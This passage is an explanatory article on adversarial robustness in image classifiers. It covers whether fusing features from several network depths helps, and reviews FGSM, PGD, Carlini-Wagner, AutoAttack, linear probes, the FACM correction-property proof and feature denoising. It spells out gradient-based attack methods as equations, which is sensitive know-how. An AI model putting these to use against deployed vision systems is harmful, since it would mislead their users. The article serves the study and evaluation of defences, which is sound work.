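# Why fusing features from several depths of a network can improve adversarial robustness

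## Attacks, network depth and ways of combining features

In research on adversarial robustness, feature fusion means letting an image classifier use features from several depths of its network to pick a class. An ordinary classifier uses only the last layer. Researchers hope that fusion will make networks less vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny, deliberately chosen changes that make a network misclassify them. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported this weakness in 2013. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports that an adversarial example often fools other networks too, even ones with a different design or different training data.

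The argument for fusion is that a network's early layers may still hold evidence of the true class when the last layer gets it wrong. Sceptics reply that an attacker who knows about the early layers can attack them too.

### From pixels to a decision

Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, trucks and aeroplanes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the input $x$ is a list of 3,072 numbers. The network passes $x$ through a chain of $L$ blocks, where a block is a group of layers that researchers treat as one stage. Write $B_l$ for the operation that block $l$ performs and $h_l$ for the features that come out of it:

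$$h_0 = x, \qquad h_l = B_l(h_{l-1}), \qquad l = 1, \dots, L.$$

Intermediate features are the features from any block before the last. A head $g_l$ converts the features at depth $l$ into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. An ordinary classifier has a single head, $g_L$, and outputs the class with the largest score in $g_L(h_L)$.

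A researcher can also fit a head to an intermediate layer. A linear probe is a single linear layer trained to predict the class from $h_l$, and its accuracy measures how much information about the class a linear rule can extract at that depth. Heads at several depths can also be trained jointly, as in the defence that *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann et al., 2024) examines.

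Each block receives only the output of the block before it, so the last block cannot hold any information about the image that the earlier blocks lacked, although it can hold that information in a form that is easier to use. For the same reason, an attacker who can change only the image cannot edit $h_3$ and $h_7$ separately. A single perturbation has to change the features in the attacker's favor at every depth that matters to the prediction.

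Fusion is any rule that bases the final decision on features from more than one depth. Let $S$ be the set of depths used and $F_S(x)$ the resulting class scores for input $x$.

- Concatenation joins the feature vectors $h_l$ for all $l$ in $S$ into one long vector and trains one head on it.
- Averaged predictions give each depth its own head and take the mean of the scores, $F_S(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{l \in S} g_l(h_l)$.
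- Voting lets each head name one class, and the class with the most votes wins.

Averaging and voting are both kinds of self-ensemble, a combination of class predictions made at several depths of one network.

### The attacker's budget

An attack needs a limit, since anyone can change a classifier's answer by swapping the picture for a different one. The threat model sets that limit. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define it as a set of permitted images around the original. With distances measured by an $L_p$ norm, the set is

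$$\mathcal{B}(x) = \{\, x' \in [0,1]^d : \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon \,\}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixel values, each rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The attacker succeeds by finding an $x'$ in this set that the classifier assigns to a class other than the true class $y$.

The $L_\infty$ norm ($p=\infty$) is the largest change to any single pixel value. Stored pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the usual CIFAR budget of $8/255$ lets the attacker change every value by up to 8, about 3% of the range. The $L_2$ norm is straight-line distance and can stay small when many pixels change slightly.

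Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is an upper bound on the network's real robustness, because the attack may have missed some adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender therefore has to show that no attack can work, while an attacker needs only one that does.

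In most of the literature, the attacker has white-box access. Athalye and colleagues define this as knowing the network's architecture, its weights and the full details of the defence. If the defence is random, the attacker knows the distribution but not the particular draws made at test time.

### FGSM and PGD

With white-box access an attacker can compute gradients. Let $J(x,y)$ be a loss that grows as the network becomes less confident in the true class; the usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ then tells the attacker, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step of full size in that direction:

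$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x J(x,y)).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why FGSM works using a linear score $w^\top x$ with $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$. Moving each input value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though each moves by only $\epsilon$. For a CIFAR image with $\epsilon = 8/255$, the rise is about $96m$. If the weights are all of similar size, moving each value by the same amount in a random direction would typically shift the score by less than $2m$. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work on them. In their 2014 tests, FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.1$ raised the error rate of a convolutional network on a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10 to 87.15%.

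Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single leap with many short steps. After each step it pulls the image back into the permitted set, an operation written $\Pi$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x J(x^t,y))\big).$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than the budget, and for $L_\infty$ the projection clips each pixel value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the search at a random point in the set. Taking more steps made the attack stronger. At a budget of eight pixel steps, their CIFAR-10 network, trained to resist attack, kept 56.1% robust accuracy against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Robust accuracy "against PGD" is therefore hard to interpret without the number of steps.

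When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images, the runs ended at nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Croce and Hein later found exceptions, which they traced to PGD's fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round. Their attack has no fixed budget to spend. It looks for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that makes the network output a chosen wrong class $t$, and in its $L_2$ form it minimises

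$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

subject to $x + \delta$ remaining a valid image. $Z(x')_i$ is the logit for class $i$. The term $f$ is positive as long as some other class outscores $t$, and the constant $c$ sets how heavily that failure weighs against the size of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest $c$ that still yields a success. At their default, $\kappa = 0$, the term $f$ gives no reward for going further once $t$ has drawn level, so the result sits barely past the decision boundary. A larger $\kappa$ asks for a lead of that many logit points.

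Carlini and Wagner's attack changes images much less than FGSM does. FGSM at $8/255$ moves almost every value in a CIFAR image by the full amount, an $L_2$ distance of about 1.74. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network in 2016, Carlini and Wagner's attack reached a randomly chosen wrong class for every image with a mean distance of 0.33, less than a fifth of FGSM's.

An adversarial example that has only just crossed a decision boundary is fragile. Croce and Hein leave FAB, an attack that produces such examples, out of their tests of randomised classifiers because a slight variation in the classifier is likely to undo its results. Adding features from a second depth also changes the classifier. If a fused network corrects a Carlini-Wagner example computed on the unfused one, fusion may therefore have moved the boundary only slightly, and the same network may not correct an example that used the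 whole perturbation budget.

Scores against the Carlini-Wagner attack also need careful interpretation. Athalye and colleagues note that any classifier should have zero robust accuracy if the distance is not capped. The informative figure is then how far the adversarial examples are from the original inputs. High accuracy against the attack implies that the distance was capped, the search failed, or the adversarial examples were computed on another network. Papers also use the name differently. In Mądry and colleagues' results, "CW" means PGD run with a Carlini-Wagner loss and the usual fixed budget.

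### AutoAttack and adversarial training

By 2020, better-tuned attacks had broken so many defences that Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning. It counts the model as failing on an image if any of the four succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that start with steps of $2\epsilon$, halve the step size when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One uses cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of logit differences, so multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change the loss. FAB looks for a minimal perturbation, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients.

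The second loss addresses a failure of cross-entropy. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the cross-entropy gradient can round to exactly zero, and PGD stops moving. One defence in Croce and Hein's tests classified 89.48% of images correctly under PGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% with the second loss. For 48 of 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack produced a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to score its entries, which numbered more than 120 by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for a new defence and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

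Their tests also showed which defences held up. The most robust models were variations on adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples made afresh against its current weights $\theta$. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}(x)} J_\theta(x', y)\Big].$$

PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training then lowers the loss at the point PGD found. Goodfellow and colleagues had done this with FGSM in 2014, but Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM with large perturbation budgets overfit to that attack and had no robustness to PGD. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% on them after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

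Many defences are combined with adversarial training, which makes it hard to tell how much robustness the defence itself adds. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. The useful comparison for a fused network is the same network with the same adversarial training but no fusion.

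### Attacking the network or attacking the fusion

Suppose a researcher adds fusion to a trained network and wants to know whether it helps. The easy test is to compute adversarial examples on the original network, through $g_L(h_L)$, and then show them to the fused one. This is a transferred attack. The harder test looks for a perturbation that defeats the fused scores directly:

$$x'_{\text{transfer}} = \arg\max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}(x)} J\big(g_L(h_L(x')), y\big), \qquad x'_{\text{fusion}} = \arg\max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}(x)} J\big(F_S(x'), y\big).$$

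If both searches were perfect, $x'_{\text{fusion}}$ would, by definition, raise the fused network's loss at least as much as the transferred example. The transferred example is optimized only against the last head and disturbs the intermediate features only as a side effect, so the test shows how those features change under an attack that doesn't target them.

Testing a network with attacks transferred from another network can greatly overstate its robustness. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported that their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 50.0% accuracy under seven-step PGD computed with its own gradients. When they computed the same attack on a copy trained only on natural images and transferred it, accuracy was 86.0%, barely below the 87.3% on unmodified images. The gap may be smaller for a fused network, because it shares its blocks with the original and attacks could well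 transfer to it more easily than between two separately trained networks.

Carlini-Wagner examples at $\kappa = 0$ are the mildest version of the test. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found that examples transferred between them more often as $\kappa$ rose, with a success rate of nearly 100% at about $\kappa = 20$.

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence, including the fusion rule. Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the whole defence end to end wherever gradients can pass through it, as they can with concatenation and averaging. Voting is harder to attack this way because a small change in the scores usually leaves the tally unchanged, so the gradient is zero. For such cases, Athalye and colleagues run the real defence in the forward pass and substitute a smooth approximation in the backward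 pass to compute the gradient.

Randomness calls for a different remedy. If a defence adds fresh noise $r$ to every image, one gradient reflects one draw of the noise and may point the wrong way for the next. Expectation over transformation averages over $n$ draws:

$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}_r[J_r(x,y)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x J_{r_i}(x,y).$$

Croce and Hein average 20 gradients per step when they test randomised defences.

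Both remedies address gradient masking, in which a defence's gradients are a poor guide for attacks, so the defence looks more robust than it is. Athalye and colleagues list symptoms: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, an attack without gradients beats one with them, or some images survive even an attack with an unlimited budget. Masking can also make an attack that uses gradients through the fusion step do worse than one transferred from another model. Zhang and colleagues found this in a real defence and overcame it by attacking a copy with a simpler fusion rule, then transferring the results. This transfer attack still counts as adaptive because they chose the copy with the defence's fusion rule in mind.

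An adaptive attack can still be too weak to test a defence properly. Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences in 2020. The designers of nearly all of them had already run adaptive evaluations, but stronger attacks reduced the accuracy of all thirteen.

Views on fusion differ over how much an attacker can do with one perturbation and a fixed budget. Fusion should make a network harder to fool if pushing the last block towards a wrong class leaves evidence for the correct class at other depths, even when the attacker tries to remove it. If the same perturbation can push every depth in $S$ towards the wrong class with little extra effort, fusion protects only against attackers who do not know it is there.

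## The view that intermediate blocks still recognise the true class

Fusion can rescue a misclassified image only if some earlier block still supports the right answer. Supporters of fusion argue that one usually does. They claim that for a typical adversarial example $x'$ the network's final answer is wrong, but

$$\hat{y}_l(x') = y \quad \text{for many depths } l < L, \qquad \text{where } \hat{y}_l(x') = \arg\max_i\, g_l(h_l(x'))_i$$

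is the class that the head at depth $l$ would choose.

A depth is useful only if a simple head classifies clean images well there and an attack on the last layer leaves that head's prediction mostly unchanged. Raw pixels fail the first condition. They still hold the evidence for the true class, since a person looking at $x'$ still sees a cat, but a linear probe on them classifies even clean photographs poorly, so including its output in the decision would do little good.

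### How a perturbation grows with depth

A perturbation within the usual CIFAR budget is tiny, yet it can completely change the network's output, so it must grow as it passes through the layers. The later this growth happens, the more blocks still produce features useful for recognising the true class.

Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues (2019), in *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation*, measured how an attack affected the features at different layers of VGG16, an image network with thirteen convolutional layers, using MNIST's handwritten digits. At each layer, they gave an image the label of the training image with the most similar features, chosen from 200 per class. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times 8/255. The table gives the accuracy of this nearest-neighbour rule in percent, with the network's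 own accuracy in the last row.

| Layer of VGG16 | Clean images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.53 | 69.19 | not given |
| 7 | 98.91 | 44.51 | 18.45 |
| 10 | 98.20 | 26.35 | 7.61 |
| 13 | 96.75 | 23.29 | 4.82 |
| Network's output | 99.52 | 19.94 | 3.89 |

Accuracy on clean digits hardly changes with depth, so the decline in the FGSM column comes from the attack. At layer 4, the nearest neighbour still has the right label for 69% of attacked digits, while the network itself classifies only 20% correctly, which fits the argument for fusion.

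Accuracy is much lower in the PGD column. It falls to 18% halfway through the network, and by layer 10, three layers before the end of the convolutional stack, it is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. Uninformative features would give close to 10%, so the lower figure means that the attack has moved the features near the training examples of some other digit. How much information about the true class the early layers keep therefore depends heavily on the attack, and FGSM is the weaker of the two.

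Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain*, looked at direction instead of class. They compared the features of a clean image with those of its attacked version by cosine similarity,

$$\cos\big(h_l(x), h_l(x')\big) = \frac{h_l(x)\cdot h_l(x')}{\|h_l(x)\|\,\|h_l(x')\|},$$

which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Their networks were versions of ResNet18, a residual network with eighteen layers, trained on photographs from ten easily distinguished classes. Similarity was about 1 at the input. It began to fall after the first layer and the first residual block, then fell further after the second block and at the final layer.

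How far similarity fell depended on the first layer. With an ordinary learned convolution, similarity at the final layer was 0.63, or an angle of about 51 degrees. When Liao and colleagues replaced that convolution with fixed filters that split each image patch into spatial frequencies, similarity was 0.89, or about 27 degrees. The second network was also more robust, with 31.2% accuracy under a PGD budget of 0.01, compared with 5.8% for the first. A network whose first-layer weights were a blend of one quarter fixed and three quarters learned reached 21.2%. So later blocks do not amplify every perturbation by a fixed amount, and changing the first layer can alter how far the features have turned by the final layer.

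Cosine similarity is limited as evidence about fusion because it ignores class boundaries. Features can rotate a long way and stay on the correct side of a boundary, or cross one after a slight rotation.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, asked whether the growth is steady or comes in jumps. At each depth $k$ they took the squared distance between clean and attacked features and divided it by the number of features $D_k$. The amplification at the next step is the ratio of neighbouring distances:

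$$d_k = \frac{\|h_k(x') - h_k(x)\|_2^2}{D_k}, \qquad A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k + \eta},$$

where $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For comparison they computed the same ratios for harmless changes, namely random crops, horizontal flips and random noise, and set a threshold for each step at three standard deviations above the harmless average.

The experiments used four attacks on four networks, each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). Averaged over the twelve combinations of network and dataset, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the threshold at one step or more, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. Random noise is the fairest of the three comparisons, because cropping and flipping change pixel values much more than an attack does, which leaves those changes less room to grow. PGD images exceeded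 a threshold almost every time, but about a quarter of the images from a Carlini-Wagner attack and about a fifth of those from AutoAttack stayed within the harmless range at every step.

The growth was very uneven. On average, the largest step accounted for 70% of the total amplification, though its position varied with the network and the data.

| Data and networks | Where the largest step usually fell | Its average share of the total |
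|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all four networks | the final linear layer | 63–90% |
| CIFAR-100, two ResNets | the last residual stage | 51–60% |
| CIFAR-100, two VGGs | the last convolutional stage | 78–80% |
| ImageNet, two ResNets | the last residual stage | 71–76% |
| ImageNet, two VGGs | the first convolutional stage | 53–78% |

Ten of the twelve combinations fit the case for fusion well, because when the perturbation grows mostly in the last stage or the last layer, the attack has changed the earlier features comparatively little. The two ImageNet VGGs count against that case, since the perturbation's largest increase comes before the second stage. Yun and colleagues call the pattern an empirical hypothesis that depends on the setting.

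The shares are calculated from the raw ratios, without adjusting for how large those ratios would be under harmless changes. If a layer's outputs take larger values than its inputs, any perturbation will appear to grow sharply at that layer. This could explain part of the CIFAR-10 result, where the step is from the last features to the logits.

Yun and colleagues wanted these measurements for a detector, which only has to flag that something odd has happened inside the network. Correcting the answer is harder, because the earlier blocks have to indicate the right class.

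### Reading the class at every depth

The most direct evidence on whether intermediate blocks still recognise the true class comes from *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). If an attacker alters a photograph of a car until the network classifies it as a tortoise, the intermediate blocks might contain signs of a tortoise, such as the pattern of a shell. Alternatively, they might still contain wheels and doors, or something that resembles neither a tortoise nor a car.

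Fort and Lakshminarayanan took a 152-layer residual network (ResNet152) pretrained on ImageNet and attached linear probes for CIFAR-10 along its whole depth. Each probe took all the features at its depth as input and was trained for one pass through the data, with the network's weights fixed. They then ran 128 attacks against the full classifier at the standard budget of 8/255, each aimed at a chosen wrong class, and recorded every probe's predictions on the attacked images.

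On clean images, probe accuracy rose from layer to layer. On attacked images, it was only slightly lower through most of the network, then dropped sharply in the last layers. The probability the probes gave to the attacker's target class rose only in those layers.

The second measurement can reveal a drift that accuracy misses, because a probe can still be right by a narrow margin. On average, the target's probability did not rise long before the probes changed their answers, as it would have if the middle blocks had been drifting steadily towards "tortoise". With 128 attacked images, the standard error on each accuracy is at most about 4.4 percentage points, so the sample is large enough to establish that accuracy collapses at the end of the network but too small to rank neighbouring layers.

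A probe's success is also stronger evidence than its failure. If a linear probe correctly predicts "car" from the features at some depth, the information is certainly there. If it fails, the information may still be present in a form that a probe trained only on clean images doesn't detect, so falling probe accuracy can exaggerate how much information the attack has destroyed.

Several differences could explain why these results look so unlike the steady decline that Asadi and colleagues found in VGG16. VGG16 has thirteen convolutional layers where ResNet152 has about 150, so the last few layers make up a much larger share of VGG16. The MNIST budget was nearly ten times larger. A nearest-neighbour lookup uses every feature, including those unrelated to the class, whereas a probe can be trained to ignore them. No one has varied these factors one at a time in the two studies' set-ups, so it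 is hard to say how far the ResNet152 result applies to other networks. It does agree with Yun and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10, where the jump came at the final linear layer in all four networks.

It is also somewhat unclear which network Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked. Their main text describes a ResNet152 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, but the caption to their full layer-by-layer results describes CIFAR-10 heads on a frozen network. If the network was never fine-tuned, its final classifier was just another linear head on features learned for ImageNet, and the experiment is weaker evidence about networks whose layers were all trained for the task they perform.

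The early probes also weaken the argument, because they are the least accurate on clean images, even though an attack on the last layer barely affects them. A fused classifier would benefit most from layers deep enough to be accurate but early enough to stay accurate under attack. In this ResNet152 that range looks wide, since accuracy collapsed only in the very last layers.

### Attacks aimed at a single depth

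The results so far concern attacks on the final output, but Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked the probes themselves. They searched for a pixel perturbation that would fool the probe at one depth, then tested its effect on the probes at all the other depths. Their main results come from 512 attacks at 8/255 and show the effect of targeting layers 0, 10, 27, 43 and 53, counting from the input.

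Each attack reduced the accuracy of the targeted probe to zero, but its effect on other layers was mostly limited to those nearby. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe a rough split into early, middle and late layers, in which an attack on one group left the other two largely intact. They call this adversarial layer de-correlation.

An attack on a late layer might spare the early ones because the perturbation has not yet grown when it passes through them. More surprisingly, when an attack fooled the probe at layer 10, the later probes still got the right answer, even though later blocks receive the image only through the features that the attack had altered. The attack had exploited a weakness in the layer 10 probe's linear rule, but the features remained informative enough for the rest of the network.

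This supports fusion because it confirms that a probe can be fooled without the information being lost. But every extra head also gives the attacker another rule to exploit, and at 8/255 none of the probes in these five experiments withstood a direct attack.

A linear approximation gives one possible explanation for the pattern. Let $m_l(x)$ be the margin at depth $l$, meaning the logit of the true class minus the largest of the other logits. The head is right as long as $m_l$ is positive. For a small perturbation $\delta$ the margin changes by roughly $\nabla_x m_l \cdot \delta$. An attacker who aims at depth $a$ and takes one full step, as in FGSM, uses $\delta = -\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x m_a)$. The changes at depth $a$ and at some other depth $b$ are then

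$$\Delta m_a \approx -\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x m_a\|_1, \qquad \Delta m_b \approx -\epsilon\,\nabla_x m_b \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x m_a).$$

At depth $a$, the change to every pixel value lowers the margin. At depth $b$, the effects of these changes add up only to the extent that the gradients at the two depths agree in sign. If the signs are unrelated, the effects nearly cancel, as they do for a random perturbation of a linear score. With 3,072 values of similar influence, the remaining effect would typically be about 1/55 of the full effect. Neighbouring blocks in a residual network should have more similar gradients, because each block passes its input along with a correction added. This would explain why the damage spreads to nearby layers.

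Fort and Lakshminarayanan did not report these gradients, so the explanation remains a conjecture. If it is right, gradients at distant depths are unrelated rather than conflicting, so lowering the margin at layer 53 would tend neither to lower nor to raise the margin at layer 27.

### The correction property and its proof

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) had already named this idea the "correction property" in *FACM* and tried to prove it. They claimed that a network's intermediate layers keep effective features for the original class even when an adversarial example makes the network misclassify the input.

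Their argument starts from what they call auxiliary classifiers. The $i$-th one reads the output of the $i$-th intermediate layer and learns to predict the class by minimising cross-entropy on the training data:

$$\min_{\theta_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[J(g_i(h_i(x)), y)\big],$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights of that classifier. In their experiments each consists of one fully connected layer, which makes it a linear probe. A correction module then joins the logits of an auxiliary classifier to those of the original network and passes the combined vector through another small trained layer. Their complete defence, FACM, adds further modules that try to repair the image itself and picks at random among all of them.

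For the proof they list the answers of the heads in order of depth. The classification sequence of an image up to head $i$ is

$$S_i(x) = \big(\hat{y}_1(x), \hat{y}_2(x), \dots, \hat{y}_i(x)\big),$$

and the last entry of the full sequence $S_n(x)$ is the network's own answer. Each possible sequence $s$ has a classification sequence space $\mathcal{V}(s)$, which is the set of all images that produce it. A longer sequence imposes more conditions, so fewer images satisfy it. If $s'$ is $s$ with further answers added at the end, then $\mathcal{V}(s') \subseteq \mathcal{V}(s)$.

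Suppose the three heads of a network label a photograph of a cat, in order, as (dog, cat, cat). The first head is wrong, as early heads often are. An attacker then changes the image until the network's final prediction is "truck", so the image no longer belongs to the set with the sequence (dog, cat, cat). It may still belong to the larger set of images whose sequences start with (dog, cat), which includes images with the sequence (dog, cat, truck). If it does, the second head still recognises the cat.

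In Proposition 1 of *FACM*, Yang and colleagues claim that an adversarial example disturbs the intermediate layers less than the final one. Their proof generalises the cat example. An adversarial example has left $\mathcal{V}(S_n)$ but "may be located" in the larger space $\mathcal{V}(S_i)$ for some earlier $i$. If $S_i$ ends in the true class, head $i$ classifies the example correctly. They treat the last head before the output as one case and all earlier heads as another.

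The sets are nested, but the proposition doesn't follow from that. The attacked cat could have the sequence (truck, truck, truck), which is outside both sets, and the proof gives no reason to think this less likely than (dog, cat, truck). The argument shows only that the definitions allow an earlier head to be right.

The nesting doesn't depend on depth either. If we listed the heads in reverse, from the output to the first block, the same sets would nest in the same way. The same reasoning would then "prove" that adversarial examples affect the output less than the first block, so it can't explain why the last layer should be the vulnerable one.

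A simple counterexample shows that nesting alone does not make an intermediate layer more robust than the last one. If a network's final block passes its input through unchanged, identical heads before and after that block always agree, so every image that fools the output also fools the head before it. The two sets of fooling images are equal and therefore still nest, but the intermediate layer is exactly as vulnerable as the last one.

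Yang and colleagues argue that their favourable cases should occur because an attacker keeps the disturbance as small as possible, so the resulting image misleads the network's output but not the auxiliary classifier. The Carlini-Wagner attack works this way at its default setting, but PGD does not, because it keeps increasing the loss within the allowed disturbance even after the network has misclassified the image.

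Their reasoning becomes valid for the smallest successful attack if one adds a condition. Let $r_i(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes head $i$ wrong:

$$r_i(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : \hat{y}_i(x+\delta) \ne y\}.$$

By definition, no perturbation smaller than $r_i(x)$ can fool head $i$. So if $r_i(x) > r_n(x)$, meaning head $i$ is harder to fool than the output, the smallest perturbation that fools the output leaves head $i$ correct. If an attacker can use the full budget $\epsilon$, head $i$ is guaranteed to stay correct only if $r_i(x) > \epsilon$.

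Fort and Lakshminarayanan's single-layer attacks bear on the second condition. Every probe they show under direct attack fell to zero accuracy at 8/255, so for the images they tested, $r_i$ was no larger than the budget at any of those five depths, and no guarantee of this kind is available there. When the middle probes survive an attack on the output, it is because the attack did not target them.

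The correction property is better read as an empirical claim about how often head $i$ still gives the true class for images that fool the output. This frequency depends on the network, the head and the attack, so it needs measuring each time. Fort and Lakshminarayanan measured it for one large network and found that intermediate heads often still gave the true class. Yang and colleagues' main test used FGSM against the original classifier alone, and their correction modules raised accuracy. When the attacker also knew about the modules, the modules corrected the output effectively only on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

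### Attacks on several depths at once

Each attack in the layer-by-layer measurements above had a single target. Asadi, Liao, Yun and their colleagues attacked the network's output and observed the earlier features without targeting them. Fort and Lakshminarayanan varied the target between runs in their layer experiments, but attacked only one probe in each run.

CrossMax is a rule for combining the probes' predictions, designed for the case where an attacker knows about all the probes. It is meant to force the attacker to produce consistent errors across the layers. The full defence was originally tested by attacking the combined prediction, but Zhang and colleagues later found that gradient masking had made it look stronger than it was. This kind of test also gives only one accuracy for the whole system, so it can't show which depths resisted the attack.

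The missing measurement would give the attacker every depth as a target within one budget,

$$\max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}(x)} \; \sum_{l \in S} J\big(g_l(h_l(x')), y\big),$$

and then report the accuracy of each probe separately. Results from single-target attacks can't stand in for it. They reveal what happens at layer 27 when the attacker has no interest in layer 27, and if the gradients at different depths are merely unrelated, an image with 3,072 adjustable values may have room for a perturbation that lowers several margins together.

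## The view that features must be cleaned at several depths

Using probes, Fort and Lakshminarayanan located most of the damage from an attack in a network's last few layers. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) looked at the features themselves in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* and saw damage halfway through the network. They proposed filtering the features at several depths, and presented the method at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2019.

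### Noise in the feature maps

A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, or channels. Each map is a grid with one value per image position, and a high value suggests that the layer has detected some pattern there. Xie and colleagues compared the same map in an ImageNet-trained ResNet50 for a clean photograph and its PGD-altered version. The attack could change pixel values by up to 16 on a scale of 256, twice the usual CIFAR budget. For a photograph of a digital clock, the clean map was active mainly around the clock. After the attack, the map was also active across the background, and the network classified the image as a space heater.

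Xie and colleagues argue that a network's layers enlarge the perturbation until false activations overwhelm those caused by the real object. This agrees with one part of the case for fusion, because it implies that the last layers go wrong while the network still contains evidence of the true class.

Only example pictures support this account. Xie and colleagues found the noise hard to measure, because adding a filter or changing the training also changes the scale of all the features. Middle layers can also be noisy even when probes on them are accurate, because a probe combines thousands of values and may give the right answer when many of them are wrong.

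Fusion leaves the features alone and lets the final decision use several depths. Denoising changes the features and leaves the decision to the last layer. If $S$ is the set of depths that have a filter, and $D_l$ is the filter at depth $l$, a denoised network computes

$$h_l = D_l(B_l(h_{l-1})) \;\text{ for } l \in S, \qquad h_l = B_l(h_{l-1}) \;\text{ otherwise},$$

and picks the class with the largest score in $g_L(h_L)$, as an ordinary classifier does.

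In a denoised network, a middle block affects the prediction only through the blocks after it. Even if its features still indicate the true class, they can't directly correct an error in the last layer, and any perturbation that gets past the last filter reaches the network's only classification head. Denoising does have the advantage of adding no extra heads for an attacker to target.

### Inside a denoising block

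Xie and colleagues' best filter is non-local means, a technique from photo restoration. It replaces the features at each position with a weighted average of the features at every position, giving more weight to positions that look alike. Let $u_i$ be the vector of all channel values at position $i$. The average is

$$v_i = \frac{1}{C(u)} \sum_{j} f(u_i, u_j)\, u_j,$$

where $f$ sets the weights and $C(u)$ normalises them. Xie and colleagues tried two versions:

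- The Gaussian version uses $f(u_i,u_j) = \exp\big(\theta(u_i)^\top \phi(u_j)/\sqrt{d}\big)$, where $\theta$ and $\phi$ are learned linear maps and $d$ is the number of channels. $C(u)$ is the sum of the weights, so the normalised weights add up to one. This is the same calculation as self-attention in a transformer.
- The dot-product version uses $f(u_i,u_j) = u_i^\top u_j$ and divides by the number of positions. It has no parameters to learn.

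Suppose $n$ positions show the same piece of blue sky, so each has the same true features $s$ plus noise of typical size $\sigma$. If the noise at different positions is unrelated, averaging them equally keeps $s$ and shrinks the noise to about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. But an attacker can choose the noise, so filtering doesn't stop every perturbation. One that shifts all $n$ positions by the same amount $c$ gives an average of $s + c$, and the filter removes none of the shift.

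The block doesn't pass the average straight on. A 1×1 convolution first multiplies it by a learned matrix $W$, the same at every position, which mixes the channels. A residual connection then adds the result to the original features:

$$u_i' = u_i + W v_i.$$

Averaging can remove real detail along with the noise, so the residual connection adds the original features back, including their noise. In the simplest case, where $W$ copies its input and the average is exactly the signal $s$, features $s + n_i$ become $2s + n_i$. The noise stays the same size but is half as large relative to the signal.

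A ResNet has four main stages, and Xie and colleagues put one denoising block at the end of each. They trained the whole network, blocks included, on adversarial examples, so $W$ could adapt to the noise that attacks produce.

### Separating the blocks from the training

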